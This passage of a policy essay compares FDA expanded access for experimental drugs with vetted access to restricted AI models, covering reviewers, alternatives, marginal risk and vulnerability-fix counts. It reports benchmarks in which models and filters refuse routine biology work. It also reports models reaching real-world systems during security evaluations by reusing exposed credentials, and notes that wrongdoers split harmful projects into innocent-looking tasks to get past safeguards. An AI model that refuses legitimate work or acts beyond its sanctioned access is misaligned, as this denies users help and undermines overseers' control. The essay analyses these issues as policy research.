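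The majority applied a test from the Supreme Court case *Washington v. Glucksberg*. Under that test, a right that the Constitution does not mention counts as fundamental only if it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", and whoever claims it must describe it carefully. The government needs a very strong justification to limit a fundamental right, but only a rational one to limit other freedoms.

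The Alliance said that American law had traditionally left doctors and patients to judge whether treatments worked. The majority found no deeply rooted right to experimental drugs. It also doubted that a constitutional right could depend on whether a drug had passed Phase 1, since the FDA could change the requirements for that phase.

Judge Rogers, who dissented with Chief Judge Ginsburg, described the right as a right to try to save one's own life. The majority replied that so broad a right could force the government to meet the highest standard whenever a law affected someone's means of survival, however unlikely those means were to work. It therefore asked only whether the FDA's policy had a rational basis, and found one in "the legitimate state interest of protecting patients" from potentially unsafe drugs, as quoted by InsureReinsure.

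Even if the Alliance had won, no one would have been entitled to a drug, because it claimed a right against the government, not against manufacturers. It also challenged the ban on profits, which it said discouraged many companies from taking part.

A scientist who wanted a restricted AI model would probably have a weaker claim than these patients, because the scientist's own life is not usually at stake and the government would be protecting other people.

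### What Right to Try changed

In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which gave patients much of what the court had refused them. Under the act, patients with life-threatening diseases can obtain some unapproved drugs without permission from the FDA or an ethics board if they have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial.

The Right to Try Act keeps other limits. The drug must have completed Phase 1, and the manufacturer must still be developing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the drug must also be under FDA review for approval or in a trial meant to support its effectiveness, and it cannot be on clinical hold. The patient still needs a physician and must give written consent. The manufacturer can also refuse to provide the drug. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) describes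 a pathway for manufacturers to "choose to provide" access.

Few companies have made that choice. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The FDA does not publish the number of patients. FactCheck.org found no evidence for President Trump's claim that the law saved thousands of lives, and the White House supplied none. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try.

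According to Bateman-House, a large company seeking FDA approval for a drug has little incentive to avoid the agency when it gives the same drug to individual patients. Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon who supported the law, now says it failed, but he credits it with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application form, which now takes about 45 minutes to fill out.

The 2018 Right to Try Act lets some patients seek unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, but the manufacturer must still agree. The FDA had been refusing about one request in a hundred, and manufacturers refuse far more. Similarly, ending government review of requests for restricted AI models would not help an applicant whom the developer had already turned down.

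### Who could vouch for a researcher

A researcher who applies for a restricted model fills the roles that the patient and the doctor have in expanded access. The researcher has the problem, decides that the model is necessary and will use it. A developer can check the researcher's identity and record, but no independent professional confirms that the researcher needs the model.

An employer could confirm that the applicant works there, has authority to test a system and uses a secure computer. It is less reliable on whether the applicant needs access, because it has an interest in the outcome. An independent researcher may have no employer. A researcher whose employer won't support a request would have to change jobs, whereas a patient can look for another doctor.

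For biologists, a university biosafety committee would be a better judge. It could ask whether the proposed work is sound and whether the laboratory can do it safely. Under the FDA's 2023 advice, an ethics board should see the reason for the request, an explanation of why the patient has no other options, and the criteria for stopping. A biosafety committee could similarly ask which questions the public model refused to answer, what the answers would make possible, who would see them and when access should end. As with ethics boards, one member could handle a simple case.

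However, the committee's members may be the applicant's colleagues, and a small company may not have a committee. Most committees also would not know whether a different AI model could do the work.

A professional body would be more independent of the employer. It could keep a list of experienced members willing to review requests and remove anyone who approved them carelessly. A physician's judgement carries weight partly because a state can take away the physician's licence. Security engineers in the United States need no licence to practise, so a professional body would have a weaker sanction. The certifications that Anthropic accepts from smaller testing firms show that a tester is competent, but not that a particular job requires a restricted model.

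The most practical arrangement is probably for the employer to confirm the applicant's authority and security, and for a named expert outside both the applicant's team and the developer to confirm the need for access. The expert should receive the same fee whether or not they approve the request, since someone paid only for approvals would have a reason to give them. This arrangement would be excessive for low-risk defensive work, where a developer could reasonably rely on identity checks and monitoring.

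### When the applicant is a critic or competitor

A drug company seldom has reason to fear a patient who asks for its drug, but an AI developer might reasonably fear that a critic will use access to find and publish an embarrassing flaw, or that a competitor will train its own model on the restricted model's answers.

OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI was then releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, which was far wider access than Anthropic was then giving to Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could still refuse anyone, so it still had to choose who got access. At the time, it was not offering the model even to US government agencies, and said it would assess their access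 through internal reviews.

Competitors sometimes get access, as Google and Microsoft did through Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had good reason to include them, because much of the world depends on their software. A small research group that had criticised Anthropic would have less to offer, and if Anthropic turned it down, the group would struggle to prove that the criticism was the reason.

A developer can fairly refuse a competitor that might copy its product, although it could often address that risk by forbidding the competitor to train on the model's answers and watching for breaches. Fear of an embarrassing publication is a much worse reason to refuse, because users and governments may need to know about any flaws it reveals. A developer can reasonably ask for time to fix a dangerous flaw before the researcher publishes it.

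Drug companies face a milder conflict of interest, and in 2015 one of them, Johnson & Johnson, created an outside bioethics panel, headed by Arthur Caplan, to develop a policy on the use of its investigational drugs. AI developers could set up a similar committee to hear appeals from applicants they had refused. Its members would need technical knowledge and no financial ties to the developer or its rivals. The committee could not review every application to a programme with thousands of users, but it could review those in which an applicant alleges a conflict of interest.

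Requests for a restricted model are harder to review anonymously than requests for an experimental drug, because the applicant's identity is part of the risk. A medical panel can judge a patient's case on the medical facts without knowing the patient's name. For a restricted model, the developer's staff could check the applicant's identity and security first, then send the proposal to an independent committee with the name removed. The committee might still recognise a well-known critic's project, but it would have no commercial reason to reject it.

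If the committee could only advise, the developer would keep its veto. Publishing the number of appeals, the committee's recommendations and the cases where the developer overruled it would make misuse of that veto easier to see. A developer could go further and agree in advance to accept the committee's decision unless it found a specific security threat.

### Whether the government should have a veto

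A government veto would not help a critic whom a developer had refused, because a veto can only block access. It could stop a developer from giving a paying customer access too readily. Officials may also know things about an applicant that the developer does not, although they have favourites and opponents too.

The libertarian Cato Institute fears that officials with power over releases would punish companies out of political favour. It thinks retaliation is especially likely with AI, because people can use AI to create expressive content. It cites the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models, for which, it says, the government relied on verbal evidence and had published no clear standard. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. Cato also calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but concedes that the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied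 to specific risks. It wants Congress to set a process in law, with clear limits on officials' power.

The Abundance Institute, another think tank, is more concerned about delay. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, it notes that the FDA approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and approved it for high blood pressure and angina only in 1978. It cites estimates that delays to beta-blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because people blame them for a harmful drug but not for the deaths that faster approval would have prevented. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

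The institute adds that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than startups or university laboratories. It also argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow.

Both organisations mainly criticise approval before general release, which is a much larger power than a veto over exceptions. Exceptions can reduce the harm from slow approval, as the FDA's informal arrangements did for patients who needed the newer beta-blockers. The Abundance Institute itself thinks early access to powerful models is reasonable for cybersecurity defenders. But the worry about political favour applies at least as strongly to exceptions, because an official who approves customers by name can reward or punish each one separately.

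Supporters of mandatory vetting reply that the government already has a veto in practice. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that rules binding every leading developer would leave less room for personal relationships than the present system. As evidence of unequal treatment, Sexton points out that officials responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although the two models had similar abilities. To limit delay, Sexton would put time limits on decisions to block a model and make those decisions reversible where possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

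Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. The first is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. It could use classified information more easily than a private company, but Sexton accepts that agencies can be slow and that the White House could interfere. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The second is private auditors licensed by the government. They would be more independent of the White House, but AI companies would pay them, so they might approve too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, who would still decide whether to suspend the model.

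Cato and Sexton disagree less about political favouritism than their positions suggest, since both want Congress to replace improvised decisions with a predictable process. Neither proposal would remove favouritism entirely, but companies would have a better chance of exposing it if they could cite a published standard.

The FDA's record suggests that government review of exceptions can be quick. From fiscal year 2010 to 2015, the agency took a median of four days to process non-emergency requests for individual patients, and it usually granted emergency requests immediately by telephone. Reviewing a security team's request might take longer, particularly at first. Copying the FDA's 30-day rule exactly would be risky, because a missed deadline could give the wrong people access to a dangerous model. Officials who needed more time could let the applicant use a lower access tier while they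 decided, as Anthropic already does for some applicants.

Sexton does not answer the objection about speech. A veto limited to a few dangerous capabilities would restrict less speech than a requirement to approve whole models, but it could still be unconstitutional if officials used it against their critics. A refused applicant would therefore need written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the agency. If the reasons were classified, whoever heard the appeal would need clearance to read them.

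## The test of no comparable or satisfactory alternative

Under the FDA's rule, a patient can receive an investigational drug only if no comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy exists to diagnose, monitor or treat the disease. An equivalent rule for AI would turn away an engineer or biologist who could do the same work well enough without a restricted model. The AI rule would need one addition, because alternatives available to the applicant are often available to criminals too.

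### What the FDA counts as an alternative

The FDA does not define "comparable" and "satisfactory" separately, but in ordinary English they cover different cases. A comparable approved therapy is about as good as the investigational drug, while a satisfactory one is less good but still adequate. A patient who has either option does not qualify for expanded access.

In its 2006 proposal, the FDA explained that a patient ordinarily meets the condition if no other therapy is available, or if the patient has tried the available ones and did not respond adequately or could not tolerate them. "Available therapy" generally means an FDA-approved product whose label covers the disease. It can also mean a treatment that the FDA does not regulate, such as surgery, or a drug approved for another use if the published evidence for it is compelling.

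A cancer patient who commented on the proposal wanted more flexibility because some approved therapies could leave people too sick to survive later treatment. The FDA (2009) replied that relative toxicity clearly matters, and that it would weigh an experimental drug's potentially lower toxicity against the approved drug's better-established effectiveness and the patient's ability to tolerate it. An approved drug can therefore be a satisfactory alternative for one patient but not for another.

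Applicants must supply fairly little evidence. According to the eCFR, they either list the options doctors would ordinarily try first or explain why the investigational drug is preferable. On the form for individual patients, the doctor describes earlier treatments, how the patient responded and why the patient lacks other options. Acceptable reasons include that the current therapy has failed or that the patient is not eligible for any registered trial (FDA, 2025). Doctors usually have this information already from routine care.

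Individual patients must also have no other route to the same drug, such as a clinical trial. Some patients cannot join a trial because they did not respond to its "active control", the established treatment that some participants receive for comparison.

An applicant for a restricted AI model might be able to use the same model through an account their employer already holds, or through a security firm that the developer has approved to work for clients. Applicants with either option should normally use it, because each additional account is another that someone could steal.

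### Applying the test to a restricted model

A public AI model can fall short in two ways. It may attempt the task and get it wrong, like a treatment that doesn't work, or it may be capable of the task but refuse, like a treatment the patient can't tolerate. An engineer with the first problem needs a more capable model, while one with the second only needs the current model to refuse less often. Giving the second engineer a more capable model would add risk for little benefit, so applicants should have to say which problem they have.

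A reviewer could then work through the questions in this table and stop at the first adequate alternative.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Would the developer's public model do? | Logs of repeated refusals or failures on the real task | One refusal |
| Would a lower access tier do? | The same task, run in that tier | The applicant's prediction |
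| Would another company's model or an open-weight model do? | A side-by-side trial, on a service or hardware the applicant can use | General benchmark scores |
| Would a specialised tool do? | A trial run, or an expert's account of what the tool cannot handle | The tool's lack of a chat interface |
| Would a human expert do? | Quotes showing cost and waiting time, or results on similar work | A general claim that experts are scarce |
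| Can the applicant get the same model through someone else? | A written answer from the employer or an approved firm | The applicant's preference for a separate account |

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is an alternative only for applicants who can run it or use a service that does. Kimi K3, for example, has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so few hospitals could run it on their own computers. A hospital's contracts might also forbid it to send its code to the Chinese company that makes the model.

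Because the developer hosts its public model, it will usually have a record of any refusals, which the applicant could let reviewers inspect. Repeated attempts matter because a model may refuse a request once and answer it later. But reviewers should not expect applicants to keep rewording a blocked request, since that would give them practice at getting around the safeguards.

For a side-by-side trial, a security team could take ten flaws it has already fixed in its own software, restore the old versions and see how many each model finds. The flaws should be unpublished, because a model might have learned about published ones in training. The developer could run the restricted model itself and report only the score, so the team could test its need for access before receiving it. The team should also decide beforehand what result would be satisfactory, perhaps eight flaws out of ten within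 a week. Otherwise it could cite any shortfall as evidence of need. Ten tasks would reveal only a large difference between the models, but a small one would not justify special access.

Specialised tools and human experts belong on the list because an alternative can be something other than an AI model, just as surgery counts as an available therapy for a patient seeking an experimental drug. Biologists can already use AlphaFold3 to predict the structures of molecules and ProteinMPNN to design protein sequences. But they increasingly have a general AI model operate such tools in sequence, and if it refuses one step, the whole process stops. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of this kind of work in which three of six leading models refused every task, although the tools were available. Running the tools by hand would still be a satisfactory alternative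 for a biologist who could finish in a few days, but it might not be for one who had to repeat the process thousands of times.

Human experts are not always an adequate substitute for a restricted model. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot and a task related to evading the screening of DNA orders. Every model beat the median human expert. The experts' average scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, and they made errors in biological reasoning as well as programming. Only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, and each task covers only part of a biologist's work. Still, a reviewer who tells an applicant to hire an expert instead of using the model should check that the expert could do the work.

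Answering all six questions would be too much to ask of someone who wants help with a known flaw in their own software. A short explanation like the doctor's would be proportionate for a low tier, and developers could require side-by-side trials only for the models with the most dangerous capabilities.

### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Good evidence now shows that safeguards stop legitimate work in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it work as an agent on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, similar to work on antivenoms, was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. One hazardous task was a request for help producing a protein, and only the attached data file revealed that the protein was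 toxic.

The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the company's automated filters, before the model reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The filters apparently reacted to words such as "pathogen", which were common in the routine tasks, while the hazards were in the data.

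The researchers chose tasks that look risky on the surface, so the figures of up to 74% don't measure how often companies block ordinary biology. They say an ideal system might still refuse some of these tasks. They also finished before Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards. But the results suggest that a refusal is weak evidence that a request was dangerous, so reviewers should not hold it against an applicant.

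A refusal is also weak evidence that no alternative exists. Weidener and colleagues gave the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A biologist refused by one company's model can therefore often get an answer from another's. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task with different targets, such as a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Stricter models were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 did this best but ranked seventh in refusal rate.

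People who do this work describe similar problems. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who helped create BioSecBench-Refusal, said in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when using the best models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher complained of refusals on ordinary academic work and objected that special access favoured selected institutions over scientists in Brazil and elsewhere. A higher access tier is little help to such a researcher, whose only realistic alternative may be another company's public model.

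The evidence for security work is less direct. Anthropic's early application form for blocked users suggests that blocks were not rare, and its same-day approval of one researcher suggests that the original refusal served little purpose. Neither fact shows how much legitimate security work the safeguards stop.

Safeguards also block some requests that should be blocked. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a wrongdoer can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A log full of refusals could therefore come from a legitimate scientist or from someone seeking a biological weapon, so it may show that the applicant needs a different model but not that the applicant can be trusted with one.

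### How close open-weight models have come

The most capable open-weight models are now good enough at hacking to affect both the applicant's need for a restricted model and the danger of granting access. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the model's weights became public in early November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how the model performed on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

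| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the safety cuts | 90.5% |

Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the score by less than ten points, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Someone with enough computing power could also train some of that material back in. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, whose weights aren't released.

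Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, has turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, since a fix shows where the flaw was. But the ability is still useful to criminals, and no company can cut off their access once they have downloaded the model.

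Open-weight models may also refuse less. In the ABC-Bench task on evading DNA screening, the wording hid the harmful purpose, yet two Anthropic models and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. The open-weight models, including the older Kimi K2.5, rarely refused anything.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The private figure may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model to a public test. None of these estimates measures hacking or biology specifically, so a reviewer could use them to decide when to run a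 new trial but not to predict its result.

### When an alternative also helps a wrongdoer

An approved drug that treats the same disease reduces a patient's need for an investigational one but doesn't make the investigational drug safer. An alternative to a restricted AI model can reduce both the need for access and the risk of granting it. If an engineer could do the job with an open-weight model, the engineer has less need of a restricted one. A criminal who got into the engineer's restricted account would also gain less from it, because the criminal could already use the open-weight model.

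Marginal risk is the harm that access adds beyond what a wrongdoer could already do with other available tools. The wrongdoer might be a dishonest applicant or someone who steals an account. This risk depends on everything the access makes possible, including uses the applicant never mentioned.

Need and marginal risk often fall together, but not always, because applicants and criminals work under different constraints. A hospital, unlike a criminal, must respect its contracts. Defenders also have to find as many flaws as they can, while an attacker may need only one. On Moonshot's test, the released version of K3.1 Pro failed 19% of the tasks and the uncut version failed 9.5%. If those results carried over to finding flaws, a defender with the released version would miss twice as many as one with the uncut version, but the released version might still be quite satisfactory for an attacker.

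| Need | Marginal risk | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A grid operator must find flaws in its control software that only the newest restricted model can detect | Weigh the benefit against the risk, and require strong controls if access goes ahead |
| High | Low | A hospital must repair its records system; open-weight models can find most of the flaws, but the hospital cannot run them | Grant access readily |
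| Low | High | A testing firm wants the newest restricted model to confirm that known flaws are fixed, which a public model can do | Refuse, or offer a lower tier |
| Low | Low | A lecturer wants to demonstrate an attack on a flaw repaired years ago, which open-weight models can also do | Use the alternative; if many people ask, relax the public model's safeguards |

The testing firm and the lecturer would both fail the FDA's test for lack of need. Refusing the firm is clearly right because access would give it abilities far beyond its task, but refusing the lecturer protects almost nobody. A developer might still refuse the lecturer to save reviewers' time, but it should not describe that as a safety decision. The grid operator and the hospital would both pass the test, although their requests carry very different risks, so a reviewer has to assess marginal risk separately.

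The marginal risk of granting access to a restricted model can fall while total risk rises, as happens when a company releases a more dangerous open-weight model. Developers could also lead each other to take more risk. Moonshot said it made its cuts to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and K3.1 Pro did score slightly below DeepSeek's model. But if every company may match the most dangerous model already available, a single careless release lowers the standard for all of them. This problem matters less for vetted access to a hosted model than for publishing weights, because the developer can withdraw access later.

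### Testing Stamos's claim about Fable 5

The best-known marginal-risk argument in this field concerns the US government's action against Fable 5 in June 2026. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and chief product officer of the AI security company Corridor, criticised the action. He said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that were absent from other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he is right, taking Fable offline denied attackers very little.

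The claim is only about which kinds of risk were present, but marginal risk also depends on their size. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro can both exploit software flaws, but K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks and K3.1 Pro solved four-fifths. K3.1 Pro could pose no kind of risk that K3 lacks and still be far more useful to an attacker. A proper comparison would measure how often each model succeeds, how long it takes and how much skill the user needs.

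It also matters which public models Stamos had in mind. If an attacker's alternative is a hosted model, the model's developer may notice the attack and close the account. Open-weight models give a stronger reason to think marginal risk is low, because nobody can withdraw them.

The lag gives some reason to doubt that open-weight models had caught up by June. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model four months behind would have matched it in August, and one ten months behind would match it in February 2027. These dates are rough, since the lag in hacking ability may differ from the overall lag, but they make it unlikely that Stamos's claim would have held for Mythos 5, which had some of its safeguards lifted.

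Stamos was talking about Fable 5, though, whose safeguards passed sensitive queries to a weaker model. Fable may have been no more dangerous than its rivals for someone who could not bypass the safeguards, so his claim depends largely on how easily an attacker could defeat them. The best test would have given attackers of different skill levels the same tasks on Fable as released and on the strongest open-weight models available at the time. Without such results, his claim is plausible for Fable but unproven, and it does not support wider access to Mythos.

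If other public models were just as capable, defenders could have used them too, so the shutdown would have hurt defenders less than it seemed. It would still have disrupted everyone who used Fable for ordinary work. People who argue that a model adds little danger because equivalents exist should usually also accept that it adds little benefit in the same area.

### How long a finding should last

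The FDA does not treat a patient's lack of alternatives as permanent. It generally limits individual access to a single course of treatment for a set period. When it receives a sponsor's annual report on access for an intermediate-size group, it reviews whether that access should continue.

A year is too long for AI. In August 2026, a reviewer could fairly have called Kimi K3, which was already in use, inadequate for serious exploit work. By early November, anyone could download K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI*, a chart that tracks 324 open models, shows their lag varying between 2.2 and 9.8 months. The average is about four months, so a finding that no open-weight model is adequate should probably expire after three months. A reviewer should also look again when a major public or open-weight release scores much higher on relevant tasks.

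Monthly renewal would follow the technology more closely, but it would burden small teams and interrupt their work. The developer could do most of the checking instead by keeping the tasks from the original trial, with the applicant's permission, and running them on each important new model. The applicant would need to respond only if one of those models met the standard agreed at the start.

Even if a satisfactory public model became available, there would seldom be a reason to cut off an applicant's access at once. The applicant would need the restricted model less, but if criminals could use the public model too, letting the applicant finish would also add less risk. A security team halfway through repairing a flaw could complete the repair and then move to the public model.

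Developers should determine whether the old model is still enough before upgrading a user to a new restricted model, even if the three months have not run out. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new tasks possible. Each new restricted model may therefore restore the gap that open-weight models had nearly closed, and marginal risk rises with that gap. If approval carried over automatically, users would gain new dangerous capabilities without this check.

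## Weighing the risk of access against the risk of refusal

An applicant with no satisfactory alternative to a restricted model must still show that access is worth the risk. Expanded access has two conditions on risk, one for the FDA to judge and one for the doctor. Both concern a single patient, so they are much harder to apply when one person gains from access and others could be harmed.

### Two risks to one patient

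In the eCFR, the doctor's condition concerns the "probable risk to the person". In simplified form, the two conditions are:

- FDA: benefit to the patient > harm to the patient from the drug
- Doctor: harm to the patient from the drug ≤ harm to the patient from the disease

The table applies both to invented figures for deaths within a year among 100 similar patients.

| Invented case | Disease deaths without the drug | Disease deaths with the drug | Deaths from the drug | FDA's condition | Doctor's condition |
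|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease, useful drug | 60 | 40 | 8 | Met: 20 > 8 | Met: 8 ≤ 60 |
| Advanced disease, weak drug | 60 | 55 | 8 | Not met: 5 < 8 | Met: 8 ≤ 60 |
| Early disease, useful drug | 5 | 2 | 8 | Not met: 3 < 8 | Not met: 8 > 5 |

The weak drug meets the doctor's condition although it kills more people than it saves, because that condition leaves out how well the drug works. The FDA's condition is stricter. A drug cannot prevent more deaths than the disease would cause, so given the same figures, any drug that met the FDA's condition would also meet the doctor's. But the doctor's figures may be different, because a patient with damaged kidneys, for example, might be far more likely than average to die from the drug.

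The doctor's comparison is easy to make because the same patient bears both risks, and the 8 and the 60 are both chances of death. Nobody has to weigh one person's safety against another's, and the patient can refuse if the odds seem poor.

### When strangers bear the risk

Using a restricted AI model puts the user in almost no physical danger. If a reviewer applied the doctor's condition word for word, nearly everyone would pass, including a criminal, because the risk "to the person" from the model is close to zero. An AI version has to count harm to other people:

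- Benefit to the applicant > chance of misuse × loss to other people if it happens

Only the risk that access adds should count, and a full estimate would include accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

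Suppose, again with invented figures, that a security-testing firm would gain $300,000 a year from access, and that serious misuse of its account would cost strangers $1 billion. The reviewer's best guess at the yearly chance of misuse is 1 in 10,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

| Yearly chance of serious misuse | Expected loss to strangers | Firm's benefit | Verdict |
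|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 | Grant |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | Grant |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | Refuse |

The decision changes from granting access to refusing it when the chance of misuse reaches 3 in 10,000, which is well inside the range of estimates. Although two of the three estimates favour access, the reviewer should refuse if all three are equally likely, because the average expected loss is then $370,000. The highest estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so not knowing the chance of misuse usually counts against access.

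A favourable total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. At the middle estimate, access produces a net gain of $200,000, but this combines a $300,000 gain for the firm with an expected loss of $100,000 for strangers. The patient in the earlier example would be weighing their own gain against their own loss.

### What plays the part of the disease

The FDA lets very sick people take dangerous drugs because their disease is already dangerous. A healthy runner could not get an investigational drug under expanded access to run faster, however large the benefit, because the runner has no disease whose risk can be weighed against the drug's. An applicant for a restricted model likewise needs to identify a danger that exists now and will probably get worse without help, such as unpatched software flaws, an outbreak or a delayed research result.

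Unpatched flaws are fairly comparable to a disease. They exist before anyone applies for access, and they persist until someone repairs them. Under the regulation, a disease's seriousness depends partly on how likely it is to get worse if untreated, and flaws get more dangerous as attackers' tools improve. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this point in November, saying that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

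An unpatched software flaw hurts nobody until an attacker uses it, so it is more like high blood pressure than a heart attack. How serious it is depends on the system. A flaw that lets a stranger shut down a hospital's records is a serious danger, but one that crashes a photo editor usually isn't. Having unpatched flaws should therefore not be enough to qualify an applicant for access.

The case for access is clearest in an outbreak, because people are already ill and delay can kill more of them, but the severity of the outbreak is not enough to justify access. If an outbreak is killing 100 people a week and access to a restricted model has a 10% chance of bringing a vaccine two weeks sooner, the expected benefit is 20 lives. If misuse could lead to a pathogen that killed a million people, access would save lives on balance only if the chance of such misuse were below 1 in 50,000. A reviewer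 could lower that chance by allowing questions about the virus already spreading and blocking questions about how to make viruses more contagious.

The case for access is weaker for researchers preparing for a future outbreak, as most users of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme are. The danger is real, but it is more like the risk a vaccine protects against than an illness that needs treatment today. A preparedness project can usually wait for a better safeguard or a narrower access tier, while a team fighting an active outbreak often cannot.

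A delayed research result is normally a lost opportunity. If a biologist publishes in June instead of January, nobody's condition has worsened because of a danger the model would have removed. Delay does sometimes lead to deaths, when the research would have produced a treatment, and the Abundance Institute's beta-blocker example shows how much harm it can do. But those drugs were already in use in Europe. An early laboratory result may be a decade from reaching any patient, and a few months saved at the start may be lost in later trials.

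A reviewer can count a faster result as a benefit under the FDA's condition that the potential benefit justify the risks, but cannot treat delay as the disease under the doctor's condition, which compares the drug's risk to the patient with the disease's. A researcher whose only complaint is delay should therefore get access when the risk to others is very low. Reviewers should not accept as much risk for that researcher as they might for a hospital under cyberattack.

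### Treating the public as the patient

The best argument for the comparison with drugs comes from cybersecurity, where the people a misused model could harm are often already endangered by unrepaired software. A hospital's patients could lose their records because a criminal stole access to a restricted model, or because the hospital's engineers never had a model good enough to find the flaw in its software. Refusing the engineers access exposes the patients to the second risk.

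If the public takes the patient's place, the doctor's condition makes sense again:

- Expected harm to the public from access ≤ expected harm to the public that access prevents

This is stricter than a direct copy of the doctor's condition because it counts only the harm that access would prevent, not the whole danger from bad software. A direct copy would repeat the mistake with the weak drug by letting a useless model pass because cyberattacks are common.

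The defence works less well in biology. A vaccine and an engineered virus could affect the same population, but the harm from refusal depends on an outbreak that may never come or a discovery that may not work. Flawed software is in use everywhere today, so the defence should be strongest for software, and developers have published results that can be used to test it.

### Counting fixes

Finding a software flaw prevents harm only if the flaw is real, someone writes a fix, users install it, and an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026 on its dashboard for flaws in open-source software.

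| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of the candidates. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September.

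KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, explains that the 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of safety, and it has grown faster than VulnCheck's comparison implies. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that it stood at 421 in September, so maintainers released about 200 fixes in the two months when the ledger gained 15. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its own products, although the numbers VulnCheck cites are accurate.

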